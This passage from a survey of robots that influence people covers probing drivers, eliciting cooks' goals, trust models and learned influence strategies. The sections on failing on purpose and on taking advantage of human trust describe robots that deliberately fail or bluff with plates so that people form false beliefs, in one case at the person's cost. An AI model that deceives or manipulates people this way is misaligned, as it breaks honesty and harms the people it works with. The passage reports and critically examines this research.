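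In the test with people reported in Sadigh's thesis, eight drivers aged 21 to 26 drove in the same simulator as in the earlier test. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The estimated probability that the driver was attentive, averaged over both kinds of robot car, was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. Probing moved the estimate in the right direction in both cases, by a statistically significant amount. The robot car also changed its behaviour as it learned. When the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed away from the intersection to make room.

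The test shows that a crude, hand-made model of distraction can separate two groups of people who behave very differently. Drivers in ordinary traffic are harder to tell apart. If a driver saw the robot car and held their speed to keep it out, this planner would classify them as distracted. The mistake hardly matters for deciding whether to merge, since neither a distracted driver nor one who is deliberately blocking the car will make room. It matters more if the robot car later uses the estimate to predict how the driver would react in an emergency.

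The same method can estimate a driver's intentions. In one simulation, the robot car had to find out whether the driver beside it wanted to merge into its lane. It slowed down and shifted away from the driver, who began to move over if they wanted to merge. The driver completed the merge sooner than with a robot car that only watched, although the robot car's reward function did not favour helping. The 2018 journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, adds an analysis of the robot car's own reward and reports that active estimation also makes the robot car more efficient.

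Both versions of the method assume that the hidden state stays fixed during the encounter. A nudge may well break that assumption, because a driver who notices it is likely to put down the phone. The robot car would then be right that the driver had been distracted, but the nudge would have just ended the distraction. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) raises a similar problem for the driver inside an automated car. A car that asks, explains and warns helps to shape the behaviour it observes, so whether established findings about drivers' attention apply depends on how the car obtained its observations.

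### Critical decision points

People with different goals, like drivers with different styles, can act alike for a long time. Making pancakes starts much like making muffins, so a robot helping in a kitchen may fetch many wrong ingredients before it knows which the cook is making. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers towards **critical decision points**, situations in which the person's next action will reveal their goal. For example, when the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are on the counter, the cook has to put the kale either in the bowl or in the pan.

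The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a "policy bank" of ways in which a person might pursue it. Averaging over the bank for goal g gives π_g(a | s, H), the probability that a person with that goal takes action a in state s after the history of actions H. The disagreement at a state is the sum over all pairs of goals i and j:

M(s, H) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i(a | s, H), π_j(a | s, H))

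Here D is a distance between two probability distributions, such as the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose the cook may be making salad, stew or pasta. If all three recipes call for a tomato next, M is 0. If the salad calls for the bowl and the other two for the pan, two of the three pairs have no action in common, so M is 2. If each recipe calls for a different action, M is 3. A state counts as a critical decision point when M is above a threshold the designers choose.

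M in this general form does not depend on the robot's current beliefs, whereas a fall in entropy does. If M doesn't depend on the history either, the robot can compute it for every state before meeting the person. But a state can score highly for separating goals that the robot has already ruled out.

The robot uses a receding-horizon planner to reach these states. It builds a tree of possible futures in which its actions alternate with the person's likely replies, predicting each reply from the goal it currently rates most probable. It scores the end of each branch for task progress and informativeness, carries out the first action of the best branch, and then plans again. The paper's general formula adds M to a cost that the planner minimises, which would steer the robot away from critical decision points, so M presumably enters with a minus sign.

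### Cooking with a robot

Ghose and colleagues tested the planner on 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. The robot and the cook took turns, one action each, and only the cook knew the recipe. A neural network trained on 300,000 sequences of cooking steps estimated the recipe from the actions so far. To keep the search small, the planner considered only the five most likely actions at each step and looked four steps ahead.

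In this version, the informativeness score compares the robot's belief about the recipe before and after a possible sequence of future actions. The task score favours actions that fit many recipes. For instance, when both oatmeal and a parfait seem likely, the robot fetches a spoon, which is useful for either. The cook then has to do something more specific, and if the cook fetches sugar instead of salt, the robot can tell that the recipe is a parfait.

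The paper compares this planner with three others. One adapts Sadigh and colleagues' information-gathering method to the kitchen. Another, an earlier planner based on critical decision points, ignores the history. The third, Bayesian Delegation, updates its belief and acts on the most likely recipe, without trying to elicit information from the cook. The table gives the number of steps beyond what the recipe required. In simulation, recipes took 18.7 steps on average.

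| Planner | Simulation, average | Real robot, kale and tomato smoothie | Real robot, nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues (2026) | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gathering | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The adapted information-gathering planner did badly because it tried to narrow down the recipe too early and fetched an onion for a smoothie. The planner without history combined items that no recipe uses together, such as a glass and a mixing spoon.

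Ghose and colleagues also tested each half of their score separately. With only the preference for general actions, the robot guessed the recipe well but wasted steps because it kept putting off the specific work. With only the term for changing the belief, it wasted fewer steps but guessed poorly. This suggests that much of what the robot learns about the recipe comes from leaving the specific jobs to the cook.

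The rules of the experiment help that strategy a lot. Neither side may wait, and nobody may repeat an action, so once the robot has done the general jobs, the cook has little choice but to do a revealing one. In a real kitchen, the cook could wipe the counter instead. The simulated cook also made no mistakes and followed the same recipe models that had produced the network's training data. On the real robot, one of the researchers played the cook and announced each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight. The 0.70 extra steps are therefore close to a best case, although the gap between the planners is large.

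### Hide-and-seek

In the second experiment, the person has a reason to hide their goal. A robot seeker tries to catch the person, the hider, who is driving an identical small robot to a hiding place. Each sees only what its own forward-facing camera shows. The seeker knows six to eight routes the hider may be following, but not which one.

A seeker that only chases the hider learns little about the hider's route, because the hider evades whenever the seeker comes into view, and evasive manoeuvres look much the same on every route. Ghose and colleagues' seeker shows itself just long enough to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight. The hider returns to its original route, and the seeker watches which way it turns.

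In all four simulated environments, this seeker caught the hider faster than seekers that explored at random or minimised their distance to the hider. In a real room, it took 27 time steps on average over five trials on each of six routes. Random exploration took 39 steps longer, and minimising distance took 24 steps longer. Software controlled the hiders in simulation, and a researcher drove the hider along an assigned route in the real room. The seeker assumes that the hider won't change routes or pretend to follow a different one, but a player who noticed the trick could do either.

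### People who change their minds

The planners described so far assume that a person has one goal and keeps it. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the cook may switch to another dish halfway. The robot then has to detect the switch and decide which earlier steps are still useful. Vegetables chopped for a salad can also go in a stew, so forgetting all the earlier steps would be wasteful.

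The robot keeps up to three subsets of the cook's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. It assumes the cook hasn't switched recipes as long as at least one subset still fits a recipe, and infers a switch when none does. It then drops past actions, starting with the most specialised, until the remaining ones and the latest action fit a single recipe.

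To find out the cook's new goal, the robot scores each action by how many of the still plausible recipes it would help. Suppose the cook has fetched yogurt, which goes into both a parfait and a smoothie. Sugar also goes into both, so it scores 2. Oats (parfait only) and water (smoothie only) score 1, and lettuce scores 0. The robot fetches the sugar, so the cook's next useful action is more likely to be one that scores 1. Such an action, which the paper calls a differentiating action, shows which recipe the cook is making.

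Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes with three kinds of cook. One never switched recipes, one switched once at a random point, and one switched once and also made a mistake on 10% of steps. They mainly compared their planner with a method by Jain and Argall that allows for changing goals but only watches, and relies on a short history. When the cook never switched, both methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the midpoint. When the cook switched, the new planner settled on the right recipe sooner. In a demonstration on a real robot, a researcher started a berry smoothie and changed to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, whereas the older method had difficulty until the final step.

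The robot can't detect a switch to a new recipe while the new actions still fit the old one, which in a kitchen may last several turns. The planner also needs two to five seconds for each action on a powerful graphics card, which is acceptable for cooking but far too slow for driving.

### The cost of probing

A probe takes time that the robot could have spent on the task. The cooking experiments measure this time as extra steps, and a robot that helps while it probes loses very little. In traffic, a robot car that brakes to see what the driver behind will do may delay that driver as well as itself, though only the robot car learns something.

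Probing is also most dangerous with the people it is meant to detect. In the nudging example, there is a 40% chance that the driver is distracted and doesn't brake, so the nudge is safe only if the robot car can still pull back in time. Sadigh and colleagues keep the task reward in the formula partly because it penalizes getting too close, and Wang and colleagues add a similar safety term. But the planner weighs these penalties against information and progress, so they don't rule out dangerous actions. Sadigh reports in her thesis that the ordinary reward function was not enough, and that in some cases the robot car got dangerously close to the human driver, collided with them or left the road.

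None of these experiments shows how ordinary people feel about being probed. Sadigh and colleagues measured the accuracy of the robot car's belief, and said that further work would have to find out which kinds of probing people accept. Their eight drivers knew they were in an experiment and could not get hurt. A driver on a public road has not agreed to be tested, may be startled, and cannot tell whether a car that drifts towards them is probing or malfunctioning. If many robot cars did this, a driver might be tested several times on one trip.

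A robot could sometimes ask a person what they want instead of acting to find out, but Ghose and colleagues argue that speech isn't always possible, that "I want oatmeal" doesn't specify the toppings or the order of the steps, and that a long series of questions is also a burden. They expect future robots to combine asking and acting, using language to narrow down the goals and actions to settle the details. A person who knows that the robot is trying to learn their goal may also show it on purpose. Probing is easier to justify between cars, where there is rarely time for a conversation, but it is also riskier there.

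## Influencing trust, willingness to adapt and who leads

A person's hidden state often changes while a robot is investigating it, but the probing robots described so far treat it as fixed. Someone who watches a robot drop a cup will trust it less with the next one, and someone who has seen a robot give way may expect it to do so again. A robot that models these changes can choose an action for its effect on the person's trust or willingness to cooperate, and benefit later in the task.

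### Carrying a table

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues studied how a person and a robot called HERB could carry a table out of a room together. The robot can go through the door facing forwards or backwards. Facing forwards is better because its sensor has a clear view of the door, but the person doesn't know this and may want to turn the table the other way. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

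A robot that always follows the person's preference will often end up with the worse plan, but if it always insists on the better plan, it will get that plan and may lose the person's trust. The researchers wanted the robot to insist only with people who are willing to change their minds, so it has to find out whether the person it is working with is willing.

It does this with the **bounded-memory adaptation model**. Each way of doing the task is a mode, here turning the table towards one goal or the other. The person looks back over the last k steps to see which mode they have mostly followed and which the robot has mostly followed. If the two differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, which represents their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. There is also a small probability that they do something else at random. The limit on memory reflects Herbert Simon's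 idea that people lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. It also keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

The robot considers five values of α and starts by treating them as equally likely. The first disagreement tells it nothing, because the person has not yet seen what the robot wants. If the person then keeps pushing their own way, the robot multiplies the probability of each α by 1 − α and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Leaving out the random actions, this gives:

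| Adaptability α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the person insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| After the person insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

The predicted chance that the person will switch at the next step falls from 50% to 25% and then to about 17%. If the person had switched straight away, the prediction would have risen to 75%.

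Suppose the better plan is worth 2 points more than the person's plan, and insisting for another step loses 0.75 points because of the delay. Insisting is then worthwhile only if the chance that the person switches is above 37.5%. The robot insists at first and gives way after one refusal. The real planner makes the same trade-off over the rest of the task and discounts later rewards.

In a pilot study with 30 people and a memory length of one step (k = 1), the person and the robot sometimes kept swapping directions, like pedestrians who step aside for each other in a corridor. When a person went back to their original direction, the robot counted this as adapting, because it had been pushing that way itself one step earlier. This happened in 23% of the samples, so the main study used k = 3.

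### When the robot gives way

In the main study, 69 people took part online, clicking a button to choose a direction and then watching a video of the result. The table started at a slight angle that made the worse plan look closer, and the researchers left out anyone who preferred the robot's plan from the start. One group worked with the adaptive robot and another with a robot that always insisted on its own plan. In a third group, the person and the robot swapped roles for a round so that the robot could learn the person's preference, a method called cross-training.

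With the adaptive robot, 57% of people switched to the better plan, compared with 26% with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the insistent robot switched, since they couldn't finish otherwise. People agreed more strongly that HERB was trustworthy when it adapted than when it always insisted, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). They rated the adaptive robot no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one. The adaptive and insistent robots did not differ significantly in how satisfied people were or how well people felt they and the robot had collaborated.

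A follow-up in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) tested whether this trust would give the robot more influence later. The 43 participants did the table task in two parts, with the robot's belief reset in between. People were more likely to adapt in the first part if they trusted the robot at the start and had little confidence in their own ability. Those who refused to adapt trusted the robot more after it gave way to them, but only 13% of them switched to its plan in the second part. They had also become more confident, having just finished the task their own way.

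Another 58 people did the table task and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, where it again started out trying to take the same side as they did. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79% refused again. Several said they expected the robot to give way because it had done so before; one wrote, "so I stood my ground". Pedestrians behave similarly when they learn that they can step out in front of a cautious robot. Of those who had adapted with the table, only half adapted in the hallway, and some of the others cited the convention of walking on the right.

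The robot's model can't represent what these people learned, because it treats α as a fixed trait. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people become less willing to adapt as they come to see the robot as more adaptable, but they didn't test this. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to tasks in which only the robot's actions have physical effects. The teams did better than when the robot strictly followed the person's preference, and people still trusted the robot.

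### Trust that changes during the task

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner in which the hidden state itself changes. They call it the **trust-POMDP**. A robot clears a table with three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass on it. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can leave the object to the robot or step in and pick it up themselves. The team scores points as follows:

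| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues represent trust as a number θ from 1 to 7, measured with a questionnaire. After each outcome e, such as the robot picking up a bottle, the new level of trust is drawn from a bell curve centred on a_e θ + c_e, where the slope a_e and the offset c_e depend on the outcome. They estimated the slopes and offsets from 222 people who did the task online. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed the same or fell slightly when the person stepped in. A failure lowered trust more if trust had been high.

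Trust affects behaviour through p, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a particular object. The probability that the person leaves the object to the robot is

P(leave it) = S(p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for failure)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If a person thinks that the robot has a 60% chance with the glass, the sum in brackets is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, and they leave the glass to the robot 14% of the time. If trust raises p to 90%, the sum is 1.8 and they leave it 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same rise in p only increases the probability from 65% to 71%.

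The robot should therefore earn trust with the bottles, which people let it handle anyway, before it reaches for the glass. The planner derives this order itself. It has no access to the questionnaire, and estimates trust from how the robot has performed and whether the person has stepped in.

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with a myopic one, which ignored trust and started with the glass because it was worth the most. Both robots always succeeded when people let them try. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher online (201 people, p = 0.006) and in person (20 people, p = 0.004). Online, people working with it stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. In person, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can.

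The experiments support the planner's choice of order more clearly than they support the model behind it. The model of behaviour fitted the data only slightly better than one without trust, even though it had more adjustable parameters. Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues say this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so a person who let the myopic robot take the glass first gained a lot of trust at once. A robot that always started with the safest object might have done as well as the trust-aware one, but they didn't test one.

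*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar trust model to plan a robot's movements through a workspace. The robot encounters incidents along the way, and a person who doesn't trust it can take over. The person's trust changes depending on the incident, whether they took over and whether the robot handled it successfully.

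### Failing on purpose

A team gains less from trusting a robot that is more likely to fail. If the robot fails with the glass 90% of the time, leaving the glass to it scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, while stepping in scores 0. In this case, the trust-POMDP makes the robot reach for the glass first, while trust is still low and the person is likely to step in.

Chen and colleagues then gave the planner the option of failing deliberately, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot reaches for the can first, to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to lower it. If the person leaves the can to the robot, the robot fails with the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass, so that the person will probably step in by then.

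Cutting the bottle reward means this strategy loses far fewer points. At the original reward, failing with all three bottles would lose 3 points, so the strategy would be worthwhile only if it made the person at least 38 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At 0.3 points per bottle, an increase of about 12 percentage points would be enough.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, the policy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. The difference is modest, but it shows that maximum trust is the wrong target for a robot that often fails. No participant worked with a robot that followed this policy, so nobody knows whether people would step in as predicted. They might also notice that the robot was failing on purpose. The model can't account for that because it assumes people don't expect the robot to deceive them.

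*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) tested a related planner with human participants. The robot chooses between the best action given what the person currently knows and an action that shows the person what it can do. For instance, it may try early on to lift a bottle that is too heavy for it. This failure is deliberate, like the trust-POMDP robot's, but it gives the person accurate information. The trust-POMDP robot pretends to be bad with bottles so that the person will correctly expect it to be bad with glasses. Teams did significantly better with the game-theoretic planner than with planners that assumed people would adapt to the robot completely.

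Chen and colleagues' robot arm couldn't speak, but a robot that could might warn the person about the glass. Speech can also keep trust high when it ought to fall. In two online experiments, *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) showed 227 people videos of a humanoid robot that either behaved normally or seemed faulty, and either talked or stayed silent. Talking almost completely prevented the loss of trust that the faults otherwise caused. A planner that updates its estimate of trust only from successes and failures would not account for this effect.

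### Taking advantage of a trusting person

Trust can also mean assuming that a robot never chooses its actions to influence what people infer about it. Losey and Sadigh (2019) study this kind of trust in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, where people try to infer a robot's goal from its actions. A robot that models this trust can choose actions that give people a false impression of its goal.

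In their example, a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. In each round, one of them can bring up to two plates. Both gain a point for every plate on the table at the end, and whoever carries n plates in a round loses θn² points. The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25, but the person doesn't know the robot's. If they did, the robot would bring two plates each round and score 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, while the person would score 4.

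With a trusting person, the robot brings only one plate in the first round. Bringing a second plate adds 1 point to the robot's score and subtracts 3θ, so a straightforward robot would stop at one plate only if its θ was above 1/3. The trusting person concludes that plates are hard work for the robot and brings two in the second round, while the robot does nothing. The robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

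A fully rational person would consider whether the robot was bluffing. If they already thought that carrying plates probably took the robot little effort, one plate wouldn't change their mind, and the robot would have to carry everything. But if they had considered a wide range of effort levels equally likely, they would end up carrying two plates as well, so suspecting a bluff helps people only if they already have some idea of what the robot can do.

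A robot can exploit a person's trust and still leave them better off. In one simulation, a robot and a person had to push a table to a target, and the robot began by pulling it the wrong way. The simulated person concluded that the robot cared a great deal about saving effort, and took over. Both did better than with robots that didn't use this model. The simulated people started with far too low an estimate of how much the robot cared about effort, so the pull at least moved their estimate in the right direction. If the person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull was wasted effort, and simpler strategies could do better.

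Losey and Sadigh also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pole on a cart with a robot's help. The robot was designed to keep the pole up but also to get the person to do the work. This matters in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely on a robot that helps too much. When the robot pushed the pole off balance at the start, people worked the controls for more of the time, but the pole stayed up for less of it. They also misunderstood the robot's goal. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that it was trying to keep the pole upright was 3.45, compared with 5.60 for a robot that always helped. However, a falling pole gives people a reason to act whatever they think the robot's goal is, so the study can't show that the misunderstanding caused the extra work.

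### Leaders and followers

A robot can also try to change who leads, as some of the driving planners described earlier do. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* defines the two roles by how each side deals with uncertainty. A follower doesn't know what the other side will do, so it chooses the action with the least bad worst case. A leader assumes the other side is a follower and chooses the best action given that assumption.

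Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same time. Going first earns 10 points, waiting earns 0 and a collision loses 100. A follower waits because going could end in a collision, and a leader goes because it expects the other car to wait. If both are followers, both wait.

In a group, the robot may not have to influence everyone directly, because some people will change course when the person they are following does. Sagheb and colleagues cite 2021 work by Li, Kwon and Sadigh in which a robot changes who leads and who follows in a team during the task.

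The robot in *LeadVLA* (2026) leads a chosen person along a route and adapts its movements to theirs. It completed more tasks than the other robot policies on the paper's own benchmark and worked in unfamiliar real places without further training there. It still did much worse than humans when the route was difficult, several people were involved and it was unclear whom the robot was meant to lead. The paper suggests that future versions could turn towards a follower who has stopped, or use gestures and speech.

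### Following a robot in an emergency

People may follow a guide robot even when they have good reason not to. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested this with a staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each participant to a meeting room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the participants were in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants came out, the robot directed them to a back exit instead of the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just seen it guide badly.

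Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study of 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Some saw the robot stop on the way to the room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. People began to question its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. It pointed some people towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and Computerworld (2016) reports that two of them still followed its directions.

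The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible reasons, suggested by the researchers, why participants followed the robot. People may have realised that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow to complete the experiment. Students may also trust technology more than most people do. The experiment shows that people complied with an unreliable robot, but not how much they did so out of trust. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

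The research group has continued to find that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't, as Wagner (2024) concluded in a talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*. But the 2016 participants had only the robot to follow. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar, 2020) points out that evacuees may follow other people instead, and that crowds heading for the same exit can cause deadly bottlenecks. The group later reported that people tend to follow the crowd rather than the robot. An evacuation robot may therefore influence people too much when they are alone and too little when they are in a crowd.

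A model in which trust is a single number that falls with every failure can't easily explain these results. Some people in the table-clearing study stopped a robot that never failed, while everyone in the main evacuation experiment followed the robot whether or not it had just failed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several numbers might describe trust better, one for each thing the robot does. Even several numbers might not be enough if people treat the same failure differently once an alarm goes off. A robot that failed on purpose before an emergency might lower the trust people report on a questionnaire without changing what they do in the emergency.

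## Learning from repeated encounters how to influence someone

The planners described so far need a designer to decide in advance what matters about a person, such as their attention, their trust or the weights in their reward function. A robot that meets the same person many times can instead learn how its behaviour in one encounter affects what the person does in the next, and then act to make later encounters go better.

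*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot car that has to slow down the driver behind it before roadworks. The first time the car brakes, the driver brakes too. But if there was no visible reason to brake, the driver may overtake the car the next time they meet. The paper's method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), is designed to learn such patterns from experience and plan for them.

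### Predicting the next encounter from the last

LILI assumes that the partner follows one strategy throughout an encounter and may switch to another for the next encounter, depending on what happened in this one. The robot never observes the strategy and records only its own states, actions and rewards. The symbol τ_i denotes the record of encounter i.

A neural network called the encoder compresses the record of the last encounter into a short list of numbers, the strategy vector z:

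z_i = E(τ_{i−1})

In the experiments, the vector had eight numbers. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody has labelled the partner's strategies. Instead, the researchers test it on the next encounter. A second network, the decoder, receives the vector together with the robot's state s and action a at some moment t, and predicts the next state and the reward r. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

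Σ_i Σ_t log P(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t, z_i)

When the partner's strategy affects how the encounter goes, the decoder can predict well only if the vector contains information about that strategy. Together, the two networks serve the same purpose as the human model g in the planning formula, but they predict the consequences for the robot instead of the partner's actions.

A third network chooses the robot's actions, given its current state and the strategy vector. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and gradually favouring those that lead to more reward. It maximises the sum over all encounters:

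Σ_i γ^i × (expected total reward in encounter i)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later encounters count for less. This sum gives the robot a reason to influence its partner, because its actions in the current encounter become part of the record τ_i, which affects the partner's next strategy. A small loss now can be worthwhile if it leads the partner to a strategy that suits the robot better. Xie and colleagues also trained a short-sighted version that counts only the current encounter. It still predicts the partner's strategy but gains nothing by changing it.

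In one simulation, the robot has to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moves one step clockwise if the robot finished the last round inside the circle and one step anticlockwise if it finished outside. The short-sighted robot learns to reach the target accurately and follows it all the way round. LILI learns to stop a little short of the target or go a little past it, so that the target swings back and forth near the robot's starting point and the robot never has to go far.

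### Air hockey

In the main experiment, two robot arms played air hockey. LILI controlled the blocking arm. The other arm shot left, middle or right, always away from where the blocker had last stood and never in the same direction twice in a row. The blocker got 1 point for each block and another point if the shot was on the left, minus a penalty for its distance from the puck.

A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of the shots. A blocker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with no strategy vector, learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44% of the last 100 shots. LILI stopped 91%. With the short-sighted version, the striker shot equally often in all three directions, but with LILI it shot left 41% of the time. The striker never shot in the same direction twice in a row, so it could have shot left at most 50% of the time. The average reward per shot was 1.15 with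 LILI and 1.0 with the short-sighted version.

This was possible because of the striker's rule. After a middle shot that ended up to the left of the blocker's centre, the striker shot left next, and after a left shot that did the same, it shot to the middle. A blocker that always stood slightly too far to the right could therefore keep the striker alternating between left and middle. Ignoring the distance penalty, a blocker that stopped every shot would earn 1.5 points per shot this way, compared with 1.33 when all three directions are equally common. So standing off-centre is worthwhile only if it reduces the share of shots stopped by less than a ninth.

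The drawback was probably greater against people. Xie and colleagues had intended to test LILI with human opponents, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, so it missed more often when people's shots were imprecise. They tested only the short-sighted version with a person, an expert who also aimed away from the last block. That version stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2020 experiments therefore show a robot influencing another robot that followed a fixed rule, but only predicting a person's shots.

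LILI also depends on the partner having a short memory. When the target in the circle simulation reacted to the robot's last 11 rounds instead of only the last one, LILI did about as badly as ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the researchers gave its encoder data from all 11. They expect people to rely on only a few recent encounters.

### Stable partners and varied partners

LILI must learn both how the partner's strategy changes and how to respond to each strategy, which takes a great many encounters. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, make this easier by rewarding the robot when its partner stops changing. Their method, SILI, maximises

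(1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward

In most of their tests, the stability reward is 0 if the partner's predicted strategy stays the same from one encounter to the next and −1 if it changes. The designer chooses the weight β.

In one simulation, a robot car has to pass a slower car before an obstacle in the middle lane. If the robot car moves to the left lane early enough, the other driver keeps right the next time. Otherwise, the other driver cuts into whichever lane the robot car last used. SILI learned to pass early on the left and was the only method that avoided every collision. In another simulation, the robot could keep its partner's signals consistent only by making a detour. LILI discovered this after about 1,250 encounters, but the detour lowered its task reward, and LILI did not keep making it. SILI learned the detour after about 250 encounters and went on to do the task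 well, because the stability reward made up for the initial drop in task reward.

A stable partner is only useful if the strategy they settle on is good for the robot. Some partners, including the air-hockey striker, can't be stabilised. Wang and colleagues ran all seven of their tests in simulation, with partners whose rules allowed the robot to keep them stable.

LILI and SILI also assume that every partner reacts by the same rules. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops this assumption. Its encoder takes several past encounters as input, because one is rarely enough to identify a person's rule. For example, if a robot pushes a different block closest to someone in each of several encounters, and the closest block always ends up at the bottom of their tower, they probably build from the bottom up. The robot trains with a group of simulated partners who react in different ways.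 When it meets someone new, it keeps the movements it has learned and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then picks the known movement with the highest predicted reward.

Parekh and colleagues tested this with 18 people, who each built 35 towers out of four coloured blocks. The robot's goal was to get people to build a particular tower, which the researchers never revealed to them, and it could influence them only by pushing some blocks closer to them than others. RILI learned to space the blocks so that people built the target tower. SILI often left all four at a similar distance, and people then stacked them more or less at random. The difference between RILI and SILI over the last five towers was highly significant (p < 0.001).

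The researchers told each participant which rule to use, because they expected almost everyone to build from the bottom up if left alone. Some built from the top down, some from the middle out and some from the ends in, and the robot had already trained on the first two. The robot therefore had to discover a rule that people were already following, which is much easier than predicting how they would change their minds.

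*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) gave people more freedom. In its game of tag, 22 people chose hiding places around a circle and a virtual robot tried to reach them. The robot started with no experience, and the researchers didn't reset it or tell it when a new person took over. Over 15,000 rounds with each method, RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it did better when people hid there. People who ignored the robot would hide there about half the time. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often against RILI than against LILI.

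This is more direct evidence that a robot with a learned strategy vector can influence people, but it is weak. Each person played an average of about 680 rounds against each method, so the last 1,000 rounds came from only about two people. The significance test can show that those people behaved differently with RILI, but it is little evidence that others would. The researchers also limited how far people could move between rounds, because in early trials everyone went straight to the opposite side of the circle.

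Learning from scratch with real people is too slow for most uses. In a second experiment, the robot therefore practised with simulated people for 10,000 rounds before it met 11 real ones. It tried to pick the same coloured block as each person. RILI matched 10 of the 11 more often than LILI, which chose the middle block, a safe option, 87% of the time. The researchers had asked people to stick to one pattern throughout, so this mostly tests prediction. Parekh and Losey also derive a lower bound on the reward the robot can expect with new people, but it holds only if those people come from the same population as its training partners.

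RILI allows for people who switch rules, but treats the switch as random. It can't represent a driver who becomes harder to influence because the robot has influenced them before. Sagheb and colleagues point out this limitation in all of these methods.

### Influence that no recording shows

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try things out on people, which may annoy or endanger them. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) avoid this by training only on recordings of people interacting with each other. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new during training. The recordings don't have to include examples of one person successfully influencing another.

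One example is a game in which two players cook and serve soup. In one recording, a player picks up a plate, realises they wanted onions instead, and puts the plate down on the counter. In another, a player notices a plate next to them and uses it to serve the soup. Neither player is trying to influence their partner, but together the recordings suggest that leaving a plate next to someone may get them to serve.

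The algorithm combines such recordings by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. At each recorded step, it moves the estimate towards

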